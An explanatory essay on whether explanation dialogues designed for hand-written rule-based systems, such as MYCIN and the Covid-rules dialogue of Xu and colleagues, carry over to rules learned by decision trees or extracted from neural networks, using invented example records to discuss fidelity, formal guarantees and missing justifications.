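# Do explanation dialogues built for hand-written rules work for learned rules?

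## Rule bases, explanation dialogues and where learned rules come from

A rule-based system is a computer program that reaches conclusions by applying a set of if-then rules, called its rule base, to the facts of a case. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, asked a doctor about a patient's infection and applied rules about bacteria to the answers. A rule-based system can record which rules and facts led to each conclusion and use that record when a user asks "why?" or "why not?". In an explanation dialogue, the user questions a conclusion in this way and the system answers one step at a time.

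Researchers designed most explanation dialogues for rules that people write by hand, based on expertise or a text such as a regulation. Algorithms can also learn if-then rules from data or by imitating a trained neural network, but these rules have no author whom a user could ask for reasons. In *Dialogue Explanations for Rule-Based AI Systems* (2023), Xu, Collenette and colleagues built an explanation dialogue for hand-written rules and left its use on learned rules to future work.

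### How a rule base reaches a conclusion

Xu and colleagues take their example from Covid-19 restrictions. Their system holds one fact, that a man named Jack is vaccinated, and the first of the two rules below. The second rule is added here for illustration.

- Rule 1: if X is vaccinated and X does not have symptoms, then X can meet friends.
- Rule 2: if X has a fever, then X has symptoms.

To find out whether Jack can meet friends, the system works backwards from that conclusion, a procedure known as backward chaining. It looks for a rule that ends in "can meet friends" and finds Rule 1, whose two conditions become new goals. The facts include Jack's vaccination. They don't settle whether he has symptoms, so the system looks for a rule that ends in "has symptoms", finds Rule 2 and makes fever a new goal. It has no fact about a fever and no rule that concludes he has one. Because it cannot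 prove that Jack has symptoms, it treats "Jack has symptoms" as false, a step logic programmers call negation as failure. Both conditions of Rule 1 now hold, so the system concludes that Jack can meet friends.

A proof tree is a diagram of the facts and rules behind a conclusion. An earlier workshop paper, Xu, Collenette and colleagues, in *Dialogue-Based Explanations of Reasoning in Rule-based Systems*, gives this one for Jack, with three nodes:

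```
can meet friends (Jack): Rule 1
 ├── vaccinated (Jack): initial
 └── symptoms (Jack): unprovable
```

The label "initial" marks a fact the system had at the start, and "unprovable" marks a statement it tried and failed to derive. "Has symptoms" is an intermediate concept, which one rule concludes and another uses as a condition. Rule 2 is missing from the tree because it never applied. A user who wants to know why the system found no symptoms needs more than the tree, and the implementation by Xu and colleagues sometimes has to make new deductions during a conversation to answer.

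### Questions about a conclusion

MYCIN offered two commands, WHY and HOW. Whenever the program asked for information, the user could type WHY to see the current goal and the rule that needed the information. HOW showed the basis for something already established. If MYCIN had held Jack's rules and had asked whether he was vaccinated, WHY would have returned Rule 1 and the goal of deciding whether he can meet friends. Using HOW on the vaccination afterwards would have returned the user's earlier answer.

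*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, first published in 1977) reproduces a real exchange with MYCIN. The program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the user types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It lists three things already established (the result of a staining test, the organism's rod shape and its tolerance of oxygen) and then gives the rest of Rule 037: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. When the user types WHY again, MYCIN moves up one level and shows the rule that uses the category to determine the organism's identity. The user then asks HOW the program established the oxygen tolerance, and it shows Rule 027. Finally,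 the user asks HOW it established the result of the staining test, and it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

Two design choices made these answers possible. MYCIN stored its goals in a history tree, which recorded whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why it had failed. Its rules also used a library of only 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into a sentence. Scott and colleagues therefore held that an explanation can consist of simply printing the rules, provided that the rules adequately show why the program acted. MYCIN's rules came from medical experts, and the designers assumed that they were medically valid. Later builders of expert systems doubted that printed rules adequately showed why a program acted, even when the rules came from experts.

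The Manchester dialogue has the narrower purpose of finding out why a user and a system disagree. In it, "why?" means "why do you believe this?", so it corresponds to MYCIN's HOW. In an example from Xu (2023), *Explanation through Dialogue for Reasoning Systems*, a user who knows that Jack has a fever asks why Jack can meet friends. The system replies with one step of its reasoning, Rule 1 with its two conditions. The condition about symptoms looks wrong to the user, who asks why the system does not accept that Jack has symptoms. The system then asks for the user's grounds. The user replies that Jack has a fever, which identifies a fact that only the user had. Formal rules determine which question or answer may come next.

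### Where the rules come from

Rule 1 is hand-written. Somebody read the restrictions and put them in if-then form, so a user who doubts the rule can check the regulation or ask the person who read it. A learned rule comes from an algorithm, and the most common way to get one directly from data is to grow a decision tree. In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024) describe an algorithm that repeatedly splits the records into groups, gives each group a single prediction, and tries to keep both the errors and the number of groups low.

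The eight invented records below illustrate this. Each gives a person's temperature, whether they had contact with an infected person, and the result of a later test. The last column gives the outputs of an imaginary neural network, which are not needed until later.

| Record | Temperature (°C) | Contact | Test result | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.5 | no | negative | negative |
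| 2 | 36.8 | no | negative | negative |
| 3 | 36.9 | yes | negative | negative |
| 4 | 37.1 | yes | negative | negative |
| 5 | 37.9 | yes | positive | positive |
| 6 | 38.2 | yes | positive | positive |
| 7 | 38.6 | yes | positive | positive |
| 8 | 38.4 | no | negative | positive |

Without any split, the best single prediction is "negative", which is wrong for three people. A split on contact reduces the errors to two, since two people in the contact group tested negative. A split on temperature at 37.5 does better: everyone below the line tested negative, and above it only record 8 breaks the pattern. The algorithm therefore splits on temperature first. It then divides the four warmer people by contact, and no errors remain. (Practical algorithms use finer measures than a count of errors, but they proceed in the same way.) Each path from the top of the tree to a final group is an induced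 rule:

- Rule A: if the temperature is 37.5 or lower, the test will be negative.
- Rule B: if the temperature is above 37.5 and there was contact, the test will be positive.
- Rule C: if the temperature is above 37.5 and there was no contact, the test will be negative.

These rules have the same form as Rule 1 and are just as easy to read. However, the threshold of 37.5 has no medical reasoning behind it. It is the midpoint between the temperatures in records 4 and 5, and 37.3 would have separated the eight people equally well. The rules also go straight from measurements to a prediction, without an intermediate concept such as "has symptoms". Real trees can be far larger, and Ciatto and colleagues point out that even a decision tree becomes harder to interpret as the problem grows more complex.

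Extracted rules come from another trained model, usually a neural network. A network consists of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numerical weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function to give the output y = σ(w · x). Training adjusts the weights until the network's errors on the data are small. A trained network has many weights, and a single one usually means nothing on its own. Rule extraction aims to put what the network has learned into a form people can read. Ciatto and colleagues counted 132 methods for extracting symbolic knowledge from opaque models like these.

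One simple way to extract rules from a network is to run it on each record and grow a decision tree from its predictions instead of the test results. In the table, these predictions depend only on temperature, so one split reproduces all of them. The extracted rules predict a positive test if the temperature is above 37.5 and a negative test otherwise.

Users know the words "temperature" and "contact", but they may not know the names of the conditions in a learned rule. *Resource Constrained Dialog Policy Learning via Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming* (2020) reports rules that an algorithm learned for choosing a conversational assistant's next action. One rule has the assistant query its database when there is a request and a condition named "pred3" holds. The algorithm invented pred3 and defined it using another invented condition, "pred2". A user who asked "why?" would see pred3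 in the reply and would have to ask twice more to reach conditions with ordinary names. The developers were still able to use the rules to trace a failed conversation to the rule for pred3, but they knew how the system worked, which an ordinary user does not.

Sometimes people supply the missing names after training. In *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025), a network learned to read handwritten symbols in a three-by-three grid while it learned logical rules about the grid. The researchers then checked which symbol each of the network's three output units responded to and labelled the units X, O and B for blank. They could read the rules only with those labels, and any explanation that used the labels would depend on the researchers having matched units to symbols correctly.

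### Accuracy and fidelity

Two measures describe how good a set of learned rules is. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the rules' answer matches the true outcome. Fidelity, which applies to rules extracted from another model such as a neural network, is the share of cases in which the rules give the same answer as that model.

The network in the table is right for seven of the eight people and wrong about record 8. The extracted rules make the same mistake. Their accuracy is therefore 7/8, and their fidelity is 8/8. Rules A to C show the opposite pattern when they serve as an account of the network: they are right about all eight people, but they match the network in only seven cases. The more accurate rules are thus the less faithful description. (Eight training records only illustrate the arithmetic. Researchers normally compute both measures on cases that they kept out of training.)

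Fidelity is an average over all records, so it can be high even when the explanation for one person contradicts the prediction. If the network makes the predictions and Rules A to C are used to explain them, the person in record 8 receives a positive prediction with rules that imply a negative one, even though fidelity is 87.5 per cent. Fidelity also compares only final answers. The extracted rules match the network on every record, but the network may still give some weight to contact, and it might disagree with the rules on a ninth person with a temperature of 37.4.

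### The question left open in 2023

Xu and colleagues began with hand-written rules and said they meant to extend the method to rules extracted from machine-learning models. They also objected to an assumption in work on rule extraction that converting a system into rules makes it "inherently explainable". They argued that long chains of rules are hard to follow, a complaint they had already made in the workshop paper about logs of a system's reasoning. This objection is sound, but it only addresses size and complexity. Rule B is a single short sentence, and a user who reads it still doesn't know why the threshold is 37.5.

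Xu asked whether dialogue can explain rule-based systems understandably and whether it can do so for an AI system with learned rules, and wrote that the work so far could answer only the first question. To answer the second, Xu planned to extract rules from deep neural networks with an existing method, REM, and test the dialogue with users. The later *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) instead covers a robot whose rules are safety limits set in advance, such as a minimum distance from people. A construction worker can ask the robot why it stopped, why it did not carry on and what would happen if the worker moved. Xu and colleagues had not yet tested this dialogue with users. Xu's web page gives the doctoral topic as dialogue explanation for neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with logical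 rules, but its selected publications include none on learned rules. The selection ends in 2023, so this is weak evidence that no such study exists.

"Can dialogue explain learned rules?" contains three questions that call for different evidence. One is whether the dialogue runs on learned rules. It requires facts, conditions and rules that the system can cite one at a time, and Rules A to C provide them. If a user asks "why positive?", the system can answer with Rule B, and if the user asks "why?" again, it can cite the recorded temperature. This simple pattern may not work with larger rule bases, numerical weights or rules that contradict one another.

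Whether the answers are true of the system depends on whether the rules or the network makes the decisions. *Dialogue Explanation With Reasoning For AI*, a poster by Xu, proposes a system in which rules extracted from a network would themselves give the advice. An answer that cites the rule applied is then true by construction, though the rules may be less accurate than the network. If the network still makes the decisions and the rules only explain them, every answer is open to the doubt that record 8 illustrates.

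The answers may still not help a user judge the decision. Xu measured understanding by how easily a user can find the cause of a disagreement with the system. That suits the Covid rules, where the user has a conflicting fact or rule to compare with the system's. Few users will have an alternative to the rule "above 37.5 and contact". The dialogue can show them that the system applied this rule without giving them a rule justification, that is, a reason to believe the rule. A regulation provides that reason for Rule 1, but only the eight records support Rule B.

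## What the formal guarantees of an explanation dialogue require

Xu and colleagues proved that every dialogue in their framework eventually ends, and that it does so by naming a fact or rule that one side has and the other lacks. The proofs don't depend on where the rules came from, so they also hold for learned rules that meet the same assumptions. Decision trees meet these assumptions with little effort, but weighted rules and votes among many trees are harder to fit to them. Even where the proofs hold, the user may learn very little from the difference named at the end.

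### Two players and seven statements

The framework has two players, normally a rule-based system and its user. Each player has a set of facts F, a set of rules R and a set of proof trees T built from those facts and rules. A rule has the form l : A → C, where l is a label, A a set of conditions and C the conclusion. Negative conditions use negation as failure. A statement is provable for a player if that player can build a proof tree for it, and unprovable otherwise.

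A dialogue starts when one player can prove a statement t that the other cannot. Neither player can see the other's facts and rules. (If they could, they would only need to compare the two lists.) They take turns, and each turn consists of one of seven statements:

| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| why(t) | Why do you believe t? |
| whynot(t) | Why don't you believe t? |
| initial(t) | I had t as a fact from the start. |
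| l : A → t | I derived t from the conditions A using rule l. |
| pass | I have nothing to ask. |
| df(t, i, j) | Player i has the fact t and player j does not. |
| dr(l, i, j) | Player i has the rule l and player j does not. |

The dialogue ends as soon as a player states a difference in facts (df) or in rules (dr).

Each player also builds up a model of the other. It consists of four sets: what the other believes, what the other does not believe, which facts the other had from the start and which rules the other has. A player who hears "why t?" records that the other does not believe t, and a player who hears "why not t?" records that the other does. When one player cites a rule, the other adds it to the set of rules, adds its positive conditions to the beliefs and adds its negative conditions to the disbeliefs. (As printed, this last update covers only rules that the hearer also has. That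 must be a slip, because a player could then never discover a rule it lacks.)

These models determine which questions are legal. A player may ask "why t?" if it cannot prove t and has recorded that the other believes it. It may ask "why not t?" if it can prove t and has recorded that the other does not believe it. Players may not repeat a question, and they may not answer one question with another, except that the reply to "why not t?" is "why t?". So when a user asks a system why it does not believe t, the system asks for the user's grounds, in case they contain something it lacks, instead of explaining why it cannot prove t.

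### Jack's sense of taste

Xu and colleagues work through an example that uses Rule 1, under which vaccinated people without symptoms can meet friends, and adds a rule about loss of taste and smell, {¬tns(X)} → symp(X), where tns(X) means that X still has both senses. Both players have both rules. One player, here the system, knows that Jack is vaccinated and can taste and smell. The other, here the user, knows only that Jack is vaccinated.

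The system cannot prove that Jack has symptoms, so it concludes that he can meet friends. The user has no fact about Jack's sense of taste. Under negation as failure, the missing fact counts as false, so the taste rule applies and the user concludes that Jack has symptoms and cannot meet anyone.

The user opens by asking why Jack can meet friends, and the system cites Rule 1. The user records that the system believes Jack is vaccinated and does not believe he has symptoms. They agree about the vaccination, so the user's only legal move is to ask why the system does not believe Jack has symptoms. The system asks why the user believes he does, and the user cites the taste rule. The system can now record that the user does not believe Jack can taste and smell. The system has it as a fact that he can, so it can end the dialogue by stating that it has a fact the user lacks. It could have first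 asked why the user does not believe Jack can taste and smell, and the dialogue would have ended the same way three turns later.

The players disagree about meeting friends because they disagree about symptoms, and they disagree about symptoms because they disagree about taste. Xu and colleagues represent such a chain as a disagreement tree. Every node is a statement that one player can prove and the other cannot, and every branch ends in a fact or rule that only one of them has. The intermediate concept "has symptoms" links the conclusion that the user noticed to the fact that caused the disagreement.

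### What the proofs establish

One group of results concerns the players' models of each other. A player may call t an initial fact only if t is among its facts, and may cite a rule only if the rule appears in one of its proof trees. The models grow only through such statements, so Xu and colleagues could show by induction that everything in the models is correct. It follows that no player has to explain a belief it does not hold.

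Dialogues provably terminate if both players have finitely many proof trees and every tree is finite. The trees then contain finitely many statements, and each "why?" about a statement can occur only once. The number of other moves depends on the number of these questions, so it is finite too.

Xu and colleagues show that the dialogue stops in the right place by proving that some legal move remains until a player has named a difference. The proof requires what they call complete deductions. If a player cannot prove t, it must have worked out, for every rule that could have produced t, which of that rule's conditions it can prove. Their Covid system works this out as needed during the conversation.

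The guarantee covers only one difference between the players, even if they have many. It also doesn't show whether the conclusion would change if the players removed that difference. Xu and colleagues planned to add "what-if" questions to address this.

### An earlier dialogue about robots' plans

The workshop paper by Xu and colleagues starts from *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021). BDI stands for belief-desire-intention, a style of programming in which an agent such as a robot selects plans based on its current beliefs. Dennis and Oren use a small language in which the plans form an ordered list and the agent carries out the first one whose conditions hold.

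In their dialogue, two participants compare their records of what the agent did. In one example, a rover stops at a waypoint and the human asks why it did not drive on. Both agree it was at the waypoint and had the goal of moving on. The human believes the terrain was safe throughout, but at time 15 the rover perceived that it no longer was. The dialogue ends once it reaches this disagreement about what the rover perceived.

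Dennis and Oren proved that the participants' models of each other stay correct and that dialogues terminate. They also proved that if the two records disagree about an action, there is a dialogue that uncovers a missing plan, a different order of plans or a different perception. This last result is weaker than the one by Xu and colleagues, since it establishes only that a suitable dialogue exists. To find it, participants should never accept a statement they disagree with and should always ask why. Xu and colleagues also covered deduction, in which one conclusion serves as a condition for the next.

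### Loops and missing values

Rules from a decision tree always satisfy the condition for termination, because each path has a finite number of tests and every test refers to the input. The proof tree for Rule B (a temperature above 37.5 and contact predict a positive test) has three nodes, one for the prediction and one for each condition.

Loops can arise when an algorithm learns rules about relations between people or things. Suppose it learns that a person is at risk if they live with someone at risk. To find out whether Ann is at risk, the system checks Bob, who lives with her. To find out about Bob, it checks Ann again, and it never stops. Xu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that backward chaining always reaches a result. It does if the rules are acyclic, meaning that no conclusion depends on itself. Before anyone uses the system, a developer can check hand-written and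 learned rules for this in the same way, by drawing an arrow from each condition to the conclusion it supports and looking for a loop.

*Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues* (Arioua and Croitoru, 2015) describes a dialogue that helps one participant understand a statement both accept as true. The explainer may not use a statement in an explanation if the other participant has asked about it and has not yet understood it. This rule stops the conversation from going in circles, but it would not help a system that is still checking Ann and Bob and has not reached a conclusion. The proof that the dialogue terminates also requires that each statement have finitely many explanations and that each explanation be finite.

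Missing values need more care than loops. In the example above, the user inferred that Jack had symptoms because there was no record of his sense of taste. The author of a hand-written rule can decide whether an absent fact should count this way. For a learned rule, the decision may depend on how a developer words the translation. Rule A predicts a negative test if the temperature is "37.5 or lower". The developer could also write "not above 37.5", which gives the same result for everyone with a reading. For a person without one, the first wording yields no prediction, but the second yields a negative one because the system cannot prove that the temperature is above 37.5. The dialogue would report either rule correctly, but the rule matches the tree's behaviour only if its wording treats missing values as the tree does.

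### Lists, weights and votes

Many learning algorithms produce an ordered rule list, in which only the first rule that fits a case applies. The following list gives the same predictions as Rules A to C: if there was no contact, the test will be negative; otherwise, if the temperature is above 37.5, it will be positive; otherwise, it will be negative. In the framework of Xu and colleagues, a proof can use any rule whose conditions hold, whatever its position in the list. For the person in record 8, who had a temperature of 38.4 and no contact, the system could therefore prove both that the test will be negative and that it will be positive. The final "otherwise" is also not a legal rule, because rules must have at least one condition.

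Writing the rules' order into their conditions solves this. The middle rule becomes "if there was contact and the temperature is above 37.5", and the last one "if there was contact and the temperature is not above 37.5". The proofs then apply, but the rules get longer, since the tenth rule in a list has to exclude the nine before it. Dennis and Oren solve the problem more directly, with a move that lets a participant state that one plan takes precedence over another. In their example, a robot has to inspect both the barrels and a wall, and the human is surprised that it started with the barrels. Each side cites its plan, and the human then states that the wall has priority. The seven statements of Xu and colleagues include no such move.

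Other dialogue systems use formal argumentation and treat contradictory conclusions as attacks by one argument on another. However, *Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation* (2025) points out that some earlier dialogue games do not extend to conflicts among more than two statements.

Weighted rules do not fit the framework as they stand. MYCIN's Rule 037 had a weight of 0.8, and in a learned system several rules may each add some support until the total passes a threshold. No single rule then yields the conclusion, so the system has no rule to cite. Two players may also have the same facts and if-then rules but different weights, so that only one of them reaches the threshold. If the rule labels leave out the weights, neither player can find a difference to name. Once neither has a question left, one player passes. The other may not pass in reply,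 so no legal move remains and the dialogue stops without a result. If the labels include the weights, the same rule with weights of 0.80 and 0.79 counts as two different rules.

A developer can get rid of the weights by writing a separate rule for every combination of conditions that passes the threshold. In a voting ensemble, for example, several trees each make a prediction and the majority decides. With three trees, three rules are enough, and all the assumptions hold. The rules predict a positive test if trees 1 and 2 do, if trees 1 and 3 do, or if trees 2 and 3 do. With 101 trees, each bare majority of 51 trees needs its own rule, which makes about 2 × 10²⁹ rules. Rules that count votes one at a time would avoid this, but a user would have to ask "why?" more than 50 times to get through the count.

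Xu and colleagues left "what-if" questions for later, and the small ensemble also shows why that matters. Suppose all three trees predict a positive test, and the system cites the rule for trees 1 and 2. The user lacks the rule that tree 1 applied, and the dialogue ends by naming it. The user and the system do differ on that rule, but the difference doesn't affect the outcome, because trees 2 and 3 would still form a majority without tree 1.

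### When two rules count as the same

In the proofs, two rules are the same only if they are identical apart from variable names. Hand-written rules about Covid restrictions can meet this condition if both players take them from the same text. Learned rules often contain numbers that depend on the data.

Suppose a system has learned that people can meet friends if their temperature is below 37.4 degrees. The user's rule sets the limit at 37.5, and Jack's temperature is 37.45. The user concludes that Jack can meet friends, but the system cannot prove it. The user asks "why not?", the system asks "why?", and the user cites the rule with the limit of 37.5. The system has no such rule, so it can end the dialogue at once with dr, meaning "you have a rule I lack".

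Every statement in this exchange is true, and the dialogue meets its proven guarantees. Yet the user does not learn that the system has a nearly identical rule. The limit of 37.4 in the system's rule never comes up, because that rule did not apply to Jack and the system only had to ask for the user's grounds. The two rules give different answers only for people with a temperature of at least 37.4 and below 37.5. The framework cannot express this because it treats "below 37.4" and "below 37.5" as separate terms, no more alike than "below 37.4" and "vaccinated".

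The same dialogue can end in a more misleading way, depending on how a developer translates the comparisons. Facts in the framework are plain statements about a case, so the developer might compute every comparison in the system's rules beforehand and store the true ones. None of those rules uses the limit 37.5, so the system would have no entry for "below 37.5", and negation as failure would make the statement unprovable. After the user gives their rule, the system could legally ask why the user believes that Jack's temperature is below 37.5. The user would reply that this is a fact, and the system could end the dialogue by stating that the user has a fact it lacks, although it already had Jack's temperature.

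Xu and colleagues describe a conversation with their Covid system that succeeds because the system and the user share a rule. Harry and Sara want to meet. The rule allows this if both are vaccinated, neither has received an alert from a contact-tracing app and neither has symptoms. The system has no record that Harry is vaccinated. When the user cites the rule, the system matches it to its own, finds the one condition it cannot prove and asks about it. The user's answer identifies the missing fact. If the system's version of the rule had differed in any detail, the dialogue could have ended one step earlier, before anyone mentioned Harry's vaccination.

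Naming a difference is therefore informative when the players share most of their rules. In the scenarios Xu and colleagues used for their user study, the two sides differed by a single fact or rule. If a developer trains two decision trees on different samples of patients, however, the thresholds will usually differ throughout. The statement "we have different rules" is then true before the conversation starts, and the first rule either side cites will confirm it. A developer could improve on this by having the system look for its own rule with the same conclusion and report how the two differ. For Jack, it would report that its limit is 37.4 and his temperature is 37.45. This small addition lies outside the framework, and the proofs do not cover it.

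The dialogue also doesn't settle who is right. Players can look up the regulation behind the Covid restrictions, but the eight records fit a limit of 37.4 as well as one of 37.5. Arioua and Croitoru let a participant who doubts an explanation switch to a dialogue in which the two sides argue about it. In *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025), medical experts with different knowledge go further and work out a recommendation together. Both formats assume that participants can argue for their rules. A system with a learned limit of 37.4 could at most report the data it learned the limit from.

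### Rules with nothing between input and conclusion

Rules read off a decision tree easily satisfy the assumptions because they are flat, with no intermediate concepts between input and prediction. This also leaves little to explain through dialogue, since the first "why?" returns the whole of Rule B and the next returns only a value from the input.

Xu and colleagues proposed dialogue as a remedy for long chains of reasoning, because it presents them one step at a time. A flat rule has only one step, however many conditions it has. The largest proof tree in their user study had 18 nodes over several levels. A flat rule with 18 nodes would have one conclusion and 17 conditions, and the system would give all 17 in reply to the first "why?". A chain also lets users skip what they already accept. The user in Jack's example agreed about the vaccination and asked only about symptoms, which led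 to a further rule. With a flat rule, the user can still choose which of the 17 measurements to question, but the reply is always that the value was part of the input. This helps if a measurement is wrong, but not if the user doubts the rule.

Some learning algorithms produce intermediate concepts, such as the invented condition pred3 in the rules for a conversational assistant. This condition would give the dialogue another level, but it would also introduce a term the user does not know, and the framework assumes that both players speak the same language.

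Many users of a learned system also have no rules of their own to compare with it. The framework lets a player ask "why not t?" only if that player can prove t. Suppose a user sees that the person in record 8 has a temperature of 38.4 and expects a positive test, while Rule C predicts a negative one. If the user has no rule to support this expectation, they can enter it into the dialogue only as a fact. The user asks "why not positive?", the system asks "why positive?", and the user replies that it is an initial fact. The system then ends the dialogue by stating that the user has a fact it lacks, namely that the test will be positive. This only restates their original disagreement, and the system never mentions Rule C or the lack of contact.

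The proofs also assume that both players reason correctly. A computer can apply a rule with 17 conditions reliably, but a person may overlook one. If the user and the system have the same facts and rules and disagree only because the user made a slip, there is no differing fact or rule for the dialogue to identify. Dennis and Oren make the same assumption and describe people who forget a belief or fail to apply a rule as an important subject for future work. The Covid system reduces the problem by offering users a menu of legal replies, so they don't have to work out the moves themselves. But the menu contains the rules that the experimenters gave them, and someone who consults a system with learned rules outside an experiment would normally have no such list.

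### True of the rule base or true of the network

Xu and colleagues prove that each player's model is correct about the other player's facts, rules and proof trees. If the rule base makes the decisions, as in the system that Xu (2022) proposed, this is all the correctness a user could need. If the network still makes the decisions and the rules only imitate it, the proofs apply only to the imitation, because nothing in F, R or T refers to the network.

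Suppose a developer uses Rules A to C to explain the imaginary network, whose prediction on record 8 contradicts them. The user sees the network's positive prediction and asks "why positive?". The player answering from the rules then has to explain a statement that the rules cannot prove. Xu and colleagues treat this as an error that ends the dialogue, and they prove that it never occurs. Their proof assumes that the player who receives the opening question can derive the statement in dispute. That assumption fails here because the prediction came from the network.

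The dialogue can also mislead the user without producing an error message. The person in record 7 had a temperature of 38.6 and had been in contact with an infected person. The network and Rule B both predict a positive test, so the dialogue proceeds normally, and the system gives the contact as one of the rule's two conditions. But the network also predicts a positive test for record 8, where the temperature was lower and there was no contact. The user correctly learns that the rule base requires contact, but may wrongly conclude that the network does too.

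The proofs cover the network only if someone shows that the rules and the network agree on every possible input. Researchers can measure fidelity on a sample of cases, but high fidelity there does not establish agreement on every input. The survey *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (2019) lists accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility as four separate criteria for extracted rules. It describes one extraction method as sound but adds that such methods, which search through combinations of conditions, do not scale well to the size of current networks. Researchers can instead extract rules from particular modules or layers, but the dialogue's answers then describe only that part of the network. They can also extract "soft" logical rules, which the survey calls less formal but more flexible. If these rules are softened with numerical weights, the difficulties with weights described above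 apply to them.

A developer can guard against the mismatch in record 8 by comparing the two predictions before each dialogue and refusing to explain any case where they differ. The same check would miss the problem in record 7. To detect it, the developer would have to rerun the network with the contact removed and see whether its prediction changed.

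## What expert-system builders found missing from the rules themselves

The builders of MYCIN found that even hand-written rules that came from doctors can leave a user without a reason to believe them. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) describes the use of those rules in GUIDON, a tutoring program for medical students. Clancey expected the job to be simple because MYCIN had done well in several formal evaluations and its explanation facility already worked, but he was surprised at how little the explanations could do for a student.

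Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into support, structure and strategy. Support is the reason a rule's conclusion follows from its conditions. Structure is how the concepts in the rules relate to one another. For example, MYCIN's rule base did not include the fact that E. coli is a bacterium. Strategy is the plan for which questions to pursue first.

### The tetracycline rule

Clancey's main example of missing support is a rule about an antibiotic: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that he wrote an essay about this rule soon after he joined the project in 1975. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. The reason takes several steps:

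```
a young child takes tetracycline
 → the drug settles in growing bones (chelation)
 → the child's teeth discolour permanently
 → this is an undesirable change to the body
 → don't prescribe tetracycline
```

The chain combines chemistry with a judgement about appearance. Every step could be expanded, and the full explanation would soon reach the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey thought an explanation could stop once it reached something the listener already accepted, and most people already accept that black teeth are undesirable.

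The missing steps matter most in unusual cases. Discoloured teeth won't kill a child but an infection might, so a doctor who knows the reason for the rule can decide to break it. *Additional Knowledge Structures*, a chapter by MYCIN's builders, adds that without the reason it is hard to know how far the age limit can safely be stretched. Later accounts also differ on the limit, with Clancey's 1982 report giving 8 years and his 1993 notes giving 7. The rule doesn't show which limit is right for a seven-year-old, but a reader who knows the reason can look up the age until which the drug affects developing teeth.

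Clancey found that the doctors themselves very often couldn't explain why a rule they followed was correct. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't describing steps they normally thought through. According to *Additional Knowledge Structures*, the builders also deliberately left out intermediate steps whenever finer steps would improve neither the program's treatment advice nor a clinician's understanding of it. This was sensible because the program's users were doctors, who could fill in much of the reasoning themselves.

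When Clancey rebuilt the rule base as a new system, NEOMYCIN, he still needed many hours of consultation with the people who had written the rules to work out what the rules were for.

### Conditions that are not evidence

Part of Clancey's work was to find out why each condition was in a rule. One MYCIN rule concludes that certain bacteria may be causing an infection if five conditions hold: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. Only the alcoholism is a medical reason to suspect those bacteria. The age condition reflects the social assumption that children are not alcoholics, and it keeps the program from asking whether a child is one. The first three conditions appear in 40 similar rules and make the program determine the kind of infection before it looks for specific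 bacteria. After Clancey set aside conditions like these four, the vast majority of the rules had only one left.

Conditions in learned rules can have similar side purposes. Rule C predicts a negative test for people with a temperature above 37.5 and no contact. But all three people without contact tested negative, including the two with normal temperatures. Rule C includes the temperature condition only because the algorithm had already split the records on temperature. A user who asked "why negative?" would be told that the temperature was 38.4, as if that counted towards a negative result.

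This is easier to discover for a learned rule than it was for MYCIN's rules. A developer can delete a condition and count the errors on the training records, without interviewing anyone. Rule C still makes no errors without its temperature condition. Rule B makes one error without its contact condition and two without its temperature condition. These counts measure how much each condition contributes to the fit, but not whether it is medically relevant.

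The order of the tests also has a clearer explanation in the decision tree than in MYCIN. MYCIN tried the rules relevant to a question in numerical order, which Clancey calls completely arbitrary. The tree tests temperature first because that split left fewer errors. This fully explains the tree's strategy, although a doctor might have good reasons to ask about contact first.

### Hand-written rules that look learned

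Some of MYCIN's rules, like paths through a decision tree, linked observations to conclusions without giving the reasoning in between. One went directly from a white blood cell count below 2.5 to a list of three likely bacteria. MYCIN had no concept of leukopenia, the medical term for a low white cell count. Clancey reconstructed the missing steps. A low count indicates leukopenia, which weakens the immune system and leaves the patient vulnerable to bacteria that normally live in the body, including the three on the list. A dialogue based on the original rule could not have revealed these steps, even though an expert had supplied the rule.

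Rule 500 assigned weights to types of meningitis according to which of five ranges a patient's spinal-fluid protein fell into. These numbers are as opaque to a reader as the 37.5 in Rule B. Clancey plotted them and asked the expert what they meant. The expert first said that a value below 40 suggested a viral infection and one above 100 a bacterial, fungal or tuberculous one. More generally, a low value pointed to an acute process and a high one to a severe or long-lasting process. The most general explanation was that infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord stimulates protein production.

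With enough patients, a developer could get part of this from data. A plot of the share of positive tests at each temperature would show whether the risk jumps near 37.5 or rises gradually, and so whether the exact threshold matters. That corresponds to the expert's first statement. The expert's later statements use concepts such as "acute process", which a learning algorithm cannot supply when given only temperatures and test results.

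### Fields for an author and a justification

*Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the book on the MYCIN experiments, mentions that MYCIN's rules had text fields for background information, such as JUSTIFICATION and AUTHOR. The program drew its medical conclusions from a rule's conditions and conclusion. The builders used the other fields for bookkeeping, literature references and similar purposes, and special rules that controlled the order of reasoning could also refer to them.

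A justification stored as a sentence in a text field is compatible with Clancey's statement that MYCIN did not represent the justifications of its rules, because a program cannot break the sentence into steps. A system could display the sentence when a user asked why a rule should be believed, but it could not answer if the user then asked "why?" about the sentence itself. To answer, it would need the reasons in the same form as the rules, with conditions and conclusions that it could cite separately.

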